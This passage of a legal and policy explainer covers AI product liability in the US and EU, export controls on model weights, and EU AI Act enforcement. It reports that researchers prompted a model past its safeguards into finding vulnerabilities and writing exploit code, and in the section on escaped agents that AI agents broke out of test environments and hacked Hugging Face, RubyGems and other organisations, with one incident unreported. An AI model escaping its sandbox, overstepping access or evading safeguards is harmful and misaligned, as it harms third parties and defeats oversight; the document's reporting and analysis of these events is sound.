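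The expert could rarely afford to train a large model from scratch, but she could fine-tune a copy or compare the model with an earlier version. For example, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025 and went back to an earlier version. Developers also test several candidate versions before a release, and their records may show that a safer one was available and what it did worse. A claimant would want those records at least as much as the weights.

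Then she has to connect the safer design to her own injury, and here the randomness of language models causes real trouble. Suppose that in repeated tests of the same conversation the released model gives a dangerous reply with probability p, and the alternative gives one with probability q. If the alternative fails only in cases where the released model would have failed too, the chance that it would have avoided this particular reply is

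1 − q/p

With p = 3% and q = 0.6%, the chance is 80%, above the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. With q = 2%, it is only 33%, and she would lose on this evidence even though the alternative is clearly safer. Some American courts reason similarly about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk. The calculation also requires the original conversation, the right version of the weights and the settings, so missing logs could defeat a case that has a good theory of defect.

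The rules vary between states. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the third Restatement's requirement in 2015 and asks mainly whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California also allows that test, but since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) a claimant there can instead show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof matters a great deal for model weights, because the developer has the training records, the rejected versions and the money to run the comparison.

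In federal court, a claimant generally cannot use a fix made after the injury to prove that the product was defective. This rule exists so that companies will not delay fixes for fear of creating evidence. The claimant may, however, use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible if the developer denies this. A developer that argues nobody could have trained a safer model therefore risks having its next release shown to the jury.

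## What does Europe's new product liability law ask of AI developers?

American judges are still deciding case by case whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December uncovered because the old directive applied only to earlier ones. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

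### Software, but not information

The directive defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. It does not define software, so judges will look to the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but do not bind courts on their own. Under recital 13, software includes operating systems, apps and AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them through the cloud. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not help it under the directive.

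Recital 13 also excludes information, so product liability does not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had held for the mushroom encyclopedia.

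Weights are hard to classify only when they are distributed on their own. Someone who sends text to a hosted model is using software over a network, and the weights are part of that software, so no court needs to classify them separately. A developer that sells weights together with the run file has sold a working program. If it sells the weights to another company that builds them into an application, they are probably a component, which the directive defines as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into a product. That definition looks wide enough to cover weights even if a court considered them information.

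A developer who publishes only a weights file can argue that the spam filter's two numbers do nothing until somebody else's program reads them. Recital 13 describes software as causing damage through its execution, and a computer executes the run file, not the weights. Under Recital 16, digital files as such are not products, except for files that control machines such as 3D printers. Legislators could have listed other kinds of data file if they had wanted to cover them.

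The claimant can reply that the excluded items are things people read, and nobody reads weights. A design file for a 3D printer is also only data, but it counts as a product because it directs a machine, and weights can fairly be described the same way. If weights were not a product, a developer could escape liability by offering the code that runs the model as a separate download. The claimant seems to have the better argument, especially against a publisher that also supplies that code, but no court has ruled on the question.

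A company could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, like the horseradish column. Under Recital 32, however, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, which weighs against this argument. The chatbot's answer also differs from the column because no person wrote it. A court might still excuse a chatbot that accurately quoted a mistaken textbook.

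### Who pays, and for what

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. A company that puts its brand on another firm's AI agent is liable as if it had built the agent, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the injured person can claim full compensation from either. A component maker avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. If an email provider set the spam filter's cut-off at 0.5 against the developer's advice, the developer would use this defence.

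A contract cannot limit this liability towards the injured person. The cap that protected Timberline from Mortenson's claim would be void against a patient, as would the disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences.

A customer who fine-tunes a model can become its manufacturer under the law if she substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. She can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part she did not affect. This defence works for a refurbished car with a new engine and defective old brakes, but it works badly for weights, because fine-tuning may change a great many of them slightly and nobody can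 say which ones produced a given answer. Her best evidence would be that the original model fails just as often on the same inputs.

Many of the largest developers are outside the EU, so a claimant may also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify anyone in Europe who is liable, she can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself if it doesn't name someone within a month.

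The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and to data that the victim does not use for work. It also removes the old rule that victims bore the first €500 of property damage. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA contrasts the law with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, and a user who loses money by following a chatbot's tax advice would be no better off than in the United States.

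### Responsibility after release

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model keeps control until it shuts the model down.

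Open-weight developers arguably keep control of a model after release because they can publish corrected weights, but they can't make anyone install them. Recital 51 protects a manufacturer when the owner ignores a security update. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a fix should therefore be fairly safe from liability, while one that says nothing may have to pay damages. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective.

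Developers are likely to rely on the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the developer's own knowledge. A developer could cite the audit experiments, in which even the best tools often missed planted behaviours. That would not help with a fault that appears in 3% of ordinary test conversations, which anyone could find by running enough of them. For a hosted model, the relevant period runs until the developer gives up control, so a defect undiscoverable at release may become discoverable while the model is still in service.

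Member states can drop the defence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Finland's draft law drops it, while the drafts from Germany, Sweden and several other countries keep it.

A claimant has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A developer that deletes its conversation logs after 30 days will have little evidence to offer if it is sued in the ninth year.

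### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Under Article 9, once she has sued and shown enough to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court may also require the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so the developer could not then hand over model weights without explanation. Recital 42 extends this evidence to documents that the developer has to create by compiling what it already holds. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order new documents, while Finland's limits them to deciding how a party presents existing evidence.

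Article 9 does not mention weights or a right to run tests, so an expert who wants to test the model will have to persuade the judge that testing is necessary. The article also does not help an auditor or journalist who has not suffered harm.

If disclosure fails or is not enough, Article 10 allows the court to presume what the claimant can't prove:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
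|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The claimant has established a defect, and the harm is typical of it | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

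The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Recital 46 extends the safety-rule presumption to products that lack a legally required logging function, which partly makes up for the missing logs.

The last presumption fits AI cases best. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant can show that her difficulties are excessive without explaining how the system works. The presumption matters more in Europe than it would in America because, according to the recital, national courts often require a high degree of probability. Evidence that would satisfy an American jury might fail under the ordinary rules in some European courts, but the standard for this presumption is only "likely".

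### Does disclosure expose secrets?

Companies object that all this will force them to disclose internal documents. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Reed Smith, warns that disclosure could extend to advice from in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged, and urges companies to protect commercially sensitive material. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the same firm, add that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts of the last presumption. They expect claimants to sue wherever the standard is lowest. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts more lawsuits.

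The directive addresses the trade secret objection. Judges must weigh the interests of everyone involved, including third parties, and must have the power to keep a secret confidential during the case and afterwards. Under recital 45, they should at least be able to limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, or to allow access only to redacted versions. These measures resemble the protective order in the New Jersey DNA case. A developer can still refuse to disclose the evidence, but the court will then presume that its product was defective, which seems fair.

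The reply is less convincing for lawyers' advice. Under Recital 42, courts should protect privileged material, but in accordance with national law, which is where Reed Smith finds the gap. Trade secrets could also be at some risk in the first few cases, because judges in countries with little tradition of disclosure have less experience running sealed reviews of software.

### The spam filter in March 2027

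Suppose a developer starts selling an email app in Germany on 15 January 2027. Version 1 of its spam filter uses the safer weights from the earlier example, 0.073 for each exclamation mark and 0.390 for each link. On 1 March the developer releases version 2, which catches more spam by changing the weights to 0 for each exclamation mark and 1 for each link. On 10 March a hospital emails a patient who uses the app to say that her urgent appointment has been moved earlier. The message contains one link. Version 1 would have scored it 0.39 and delivered it, but version 2 scores it 1 and files it as spam. The patient misses the appointment and her illness gets worse. On 20 March the developer goes back to version 1.

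She sues, presenting the message in her spam folder, the hospital's record of sending it, and a doctor's report that the delay harmed her. This evidence should make her claim plausible, which allows the court to order the developer to disclose its own. The court can order the release log, to establish which version was running on 10 March, and both sets of weights, the tests the developer ran on them, the emails it used for retraining, and any complaints after 1 March. If the developer says the weights are secret, the judge can restrict access to her expert, who can work out the two scores in a minute.

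The developer can't argue that the app was fine when she bought it, because its update caused the problem. But going back to version 1 does not prove that there was a defect. The developer's best defence is that a misfiled email is only an inconvenience, because under the directive a defect depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect, not on how well the product works. She would answer that hospital messages are a foreseeable use of email, and she would have a much stronger case if the developer had advertised the app to patients. The court could reduce her compensation if she was negligent in not checking her spam folder.

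If the developer refuses to disclose anything, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant must still prove that she was harmed and that the lost message caused the harm. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but it would need the test results it has withheld.

The new law's start date could change which rules apply. If version 1 had gone on sale in June 2026, the 1985 rules would apply unless the March update was a substantial modification. In that case, recital 40 treats the app as newly supplied on 1 March. Whether the update counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the developer's original risk assessment foresaw such a change. The developer holds that document, so the claimant may need the developer to disclose it before she can tell whether the new law's disclosure rules apply to her. The same difficulty will affect people harmed by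 updated versions of any AI model released before 9 December.

### The same filter, given away

Now suppose a university laboratory trains version 2 as a research project. On 1 March 2027 it posts the weights, code and training emails under an open-source licence, without asking for money or personal data. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the patient downloads the filter and runs it herself, she has no claim under the directive, though she could still sue for negligence under national law. The laboratory doesn't have to disclose evidence under Article 9, but she already has the weights and the emails.

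If an email company builds the laboratory's weights into an app it sells, the company is liable for their defects as though it had trained them, while the laboratory remains exempt. The company would have to disclose its own tests, the complaints it received and the date it adopted the weights. It could not produce the laboratory's unpublished records, and the directive leaves the rules on obtaining evidence from third parties to national law.

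Few of the best-known open-weight models would qualify for the open-source exemption. Recital 14 describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and distribute it. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbids some uses, so a developer could lose the exemption because of its safety terms. Companies also have trouble showing that a release is not commercial, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian software maker, is not certain about free tools on company websites, but thinks the business context matters more than the price (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). A company that cannot use the exemption may do better to argue that its weights are information rather than software.

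### Which countries are ready

The new product liability law is an EU directive, so each member state has to write it into national law before a claimant can use it against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and at least five of the 27 member states had done so by the start of that month. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August. Slovakia has followed, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), and Januschewsky reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October.

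In late November, Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as having only draft laws. In August, Reed Smith described the Dutch bill as on course for adoption in the autumn and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

The European Commission can take governments to court for missing a directive's deadline, starting with a formal letter that gives them two months to respond. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission sent such letters in September over several other directives. Meanwhile, a patient in Vienna would have to rely on Austria's 1988 law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Bulgaria's draft would apply its new rules retroactively to products released after 8 December.

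### The AI liability law that Europe dropped

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU rules. It would have complemented the product directive, which requires a defect but not fault, by helping people who sued for fault under national law. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence to someone who had not yet sued.

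The withdrawn proposal would have covered any harm that national law compensates, which would have helped people the product directive leaves out. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment model has suffered no injury and lost no property, but under the proposal she could have asked a court for evidence about the model before deciding whether to sue.

The European Parliament debated reviving the proposal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

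The product directive does not cover harm that a model causes before its developer has released it or used it commercially in the EU. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. The directive also would not have helped Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026, because companies cannot claim under it.

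## What happens when weights are controlled as an export?

Product liability law applies after a model has hurt someone, but an export control can keep the model away from people beforehand, without proof of harm or a defect. In June 2026 the US government used an export control against Anthropic, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest models worldwide.

### Technology, source code and object code

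The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines what counts as an export of civilian items that could also have military uses. The plainest case is a "shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes emailing a file to Toronto. The law also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. A release happens when the foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone shares it in speech or writing.

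Technology here means information that people need to develop, produce or use something. Object code is left out of deemed exports, so a foreign employee can work with a compiled program in Ohio without triggering the rule. The definitions of export and release do not mention weights, and the category a regulator chooses for them makes a practical difference. Suppose the spam filter's developer is in Ohio and employs a Canadian engineer:

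| What the developer does with the weights | If weights are technology | If weights are object code |
|---|---|---|
| Emails them to Toronto | Export | Export |
| Gives them to the Canadian engineer in Ohio | Deemed export to Canada | Not an export |
| Publishes them for anyone to download | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

Weights could arguably be classified as software, because they are as unreadable as object code, or as technology, because they are information needed to run the model. Under either classification, the developer would need a licence to export them only if the government had put them on its control list or restricted the destination, the user or the use.

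An item's form can matter as much as its content. The export regulations do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they generally cover the same code on a disk. This distinction goes back to the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security put some model weights on the export control list for the first time. It classified them as technology, under the number 4E091, so showing them to a foreign engineer would be a deemed export. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations included later fine-tuning but not data collection.

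Companies would need a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and the bureau would refuse applications by default. It made exceptions for 18 of the United States' closest partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based there could receive weights without a licence if they took specified security measures, and could keep them anywhere except in countries of concern such as China. Foreign engineers who worked for companies based in the United States or the 18 countries needed no licence to see the weights.

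The bureau's reasoning applied only to weights, which a thief can instantly copy anywhere. The bureau stated that it was adding no restrictions on access to hosted models through apps or programming interfaces.

Published weights were exempt, partly because small research groups use them to study safety, and this exemption also limited the control on closed models. If matching the best open-weight model would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, since there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone could download. A company could also train published weights further and keep the result closed without a licence. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁶, whichever was higher, so the limit in this example is 10²⁶.

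The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The department has not enforced the rule since, but the provision on weights trained abroad was still in the bureau's published regulations in April 2026.

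### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

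On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to release it to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

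Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to privately tell a company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited one power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and another to prevent items from reaching foreign military intelligence.

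The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could have repeated the test on models already on sale. The government's evidence is harder to check. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, and that a different part of the Commerce Department does such work.

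Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed restricted until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and it became available again the next day.

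By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

1. Agencies will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
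2. Anthropic will quickly investigate significant bypasses and report them to the government.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work with other companies towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to four security commitments. None of these commitments concerns foreign users, although the order was about them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign users' access.

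Anthropic did not go to court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on whether the Commerce Department had the power it used.

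### Does answering a prompt export the model?

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question, an answer crosses the border but the weights do not. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie (2026) describes what crosses as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model remotely is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown points out that the opinions are still on the bureau's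 website.

Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Commerce could answer that legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, but it would have more trouble explaining away its own opinions.

According to the essay, the government will probably argue that access amounts to release because a rival can distill the model from its answers. The essay's counterargument is that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation requires bulk querying, which might justify limiting the number of queries but would hardly justify banning a lawyer from asking one question.

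Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks weights fit export control law best, but that controlling them would not affect ordinary users. The control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the people needed to fix the safeguards.

He also suggests that dangerous answers may themselves be technology. If a foreign user gets working attack code from Fable, that code may be information necessary to develop or use an item the regulations already control. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models, not any outputs, and did not identify which controlled items the outputs would help anyone make. Also, answers that nobody has requested yet are at most potential access.

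Treating answers as technology seems the strongest basis for restricting particular answers. But Rozenshtein thinks that to justify a precautionary ban on all foreign access this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

The order's breadth is a separate problem. The military intelligence provision names a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order applied equally to Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for the concern, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The emerging technology provision includes a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo,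 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether his department had followed this process. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need other departments' approval.

The government could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, which covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which could include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list. That would tell every developer what is controlled, but it would not settle whether a prompt is an export.

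### China's draft list

China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or API. The draft therefore draws the line roughly where the American bureau did in January 2025, not where Lutnick did in June 2026.

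Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so outside researchers could keep testing the Chinese open-weight models they already have. New open-source releases might need a licence, but the process would be simplified. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

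### Export control as a safety tool

The main advantage of export control is speed. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the release and had its effect the same evening, without a hearing or an injured claimant. It also went to the company that could switch the model off, so nobody had to work out which firm in a chain was responsible. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", which gives them a reason to cooperate with the voluntary US testing framework.

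An export control restricts who may have a model, but the danger in June came from what the model would do in response to clever prompts. The order as written let any American keep using Fable. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, returned before Fable because its users were on an approved list. That priority is defensible for organisations that protect power grids, but it shows how little the control depended on the model's behaviour. The fix was a new classifier in front of the model, which a control on the weights alone would not have required.

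The control could also stop evaluators from checking models. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the UK AI Security Institute before launch. Under the June letter, the institute would have needed a licence even to send a prompt to see whether the flaw was fixed. The 2025 rule was less strict for evaluators from the 18 partner countries, but an auditor from an Indian firm seeking to inspect closed weights would have faced a presumption of refusal. Remote white-box access might not have avoided this, since inspecting weights on a screen looks much more like a release than chatting with the model does.

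"Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned the wording of this one because journalists obtained it. Other developers could not tell whether their models were at risk, and users could not tell what would restore access to Fable. The four members of Congress had to ask which criteria would restore access and whether the department had applied the same standard to other models. An outside auditor would have had no published standard for checking whether Anthropic had satisfied the government.

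Export law also provides no compensation to injured people. Its penalties are for breaking the licence rules and go to the government, so a company that complies with its licence owes victims nothing under export law, however much harm it causes. Some harms involve no export, such as when an American developer's spam filter hides an American hospital's message from an American patient.

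## Which safety duties apply whatever weights are called?

The European Union, California and New York have laws that apply whether or not the weights cross a border, and whether they are classed as speech, a secret or a product. These laws select models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, and they place duties on the developer before the model has hurt anyone. They don't cover the spam filter, which uses 12 operations per email and would need about 8 × 10²³ training emails to cross the EU's threshold.

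### Counting operations

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with fewer operations because of its abilities or impact.

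A developer can do the sum before training begins. At six operations per weight for each token of text, a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just under the line. Another two trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵, and its developer would owe the full set of duties, although users could hardly tell the two models apart. The line is arbitrary, but nobody has to decide what weights are in order to apply it.

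A count of training operations can miss capable models. A distilled model may perform nearly as well as a much larger one after far less training, and the networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly took no training. Those networks only play simple games, but a law based on training operations would not cover a dangerous network made the same way. The European Commission could use its power to add such models. California would have to amend its statute, although a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

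The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the extra duties on the largest models, those with systemic risk, apply even if the developer publishes the weights. Open-source developers may be exempt from some of the basic duties, which apply to models trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

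The European Commission can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If the answers fall short, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

That list does not mention weights, and a developer could fairly argue that trained weights are not source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, removes most of the doubt by listing access to model weights separately from access to source code. It also covers the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees have. A developer could still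 raise the point in court, because an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act it implements. However, the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include a weights file.

The same regulation addresses several of the auditors' complaints. The Commission can order the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the developer to train its model to pass them. The developer also may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the expert's independence, but it could count against the evaluators who know these models best, because developers have hired them.

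Companies cannot refuse officials' requests for data on the ground of trade secrecy. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* text, officials must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information is shared confidentially with narrower audiences, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. Deletion reduces the risk of leaks, but an injured person may have ten years to sue under the product liability directive, and by then the regulator may no longer hold the evidence it examined.

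If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer may see the evidence against it, but unredacted documents go only to named outside lawyers and experts, under terms much like an American protective order. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can incur it just by refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

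The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A recall would work on a hosted model, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

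### The agents that escaped

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

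Some lawyers think these incidents fall outside the Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

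Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because the risks a developer must assess include those from a model's development. But only the provider of a general-purpose model has to assess them, so the argument works only if the model counts as one. The Commission's case is fairly strong for a test version of a product that later goes on sale, but much weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases.

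The reporting duty is also vague about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes code for programmers. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had only been trying to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

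A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares says the report was required, while Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about the threshold for reporting. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

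The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A company that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

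### California and New York

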